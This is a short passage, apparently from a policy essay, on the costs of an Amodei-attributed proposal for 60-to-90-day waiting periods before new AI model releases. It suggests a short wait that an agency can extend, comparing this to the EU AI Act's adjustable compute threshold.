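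Amodei's approach has the opposite weakness. If takeoff is slow, companies would still have to wait 60 to 90 days with every new model, and the public would get better medicines or software somewhat later. Legislators could shorten these delays by setting a short wait and letting an agency extend it when a trigger is met, much as the EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust its computing threshold without a new law. They would have to choose the trigger now, while they still disagree about whether it will ever be needed.
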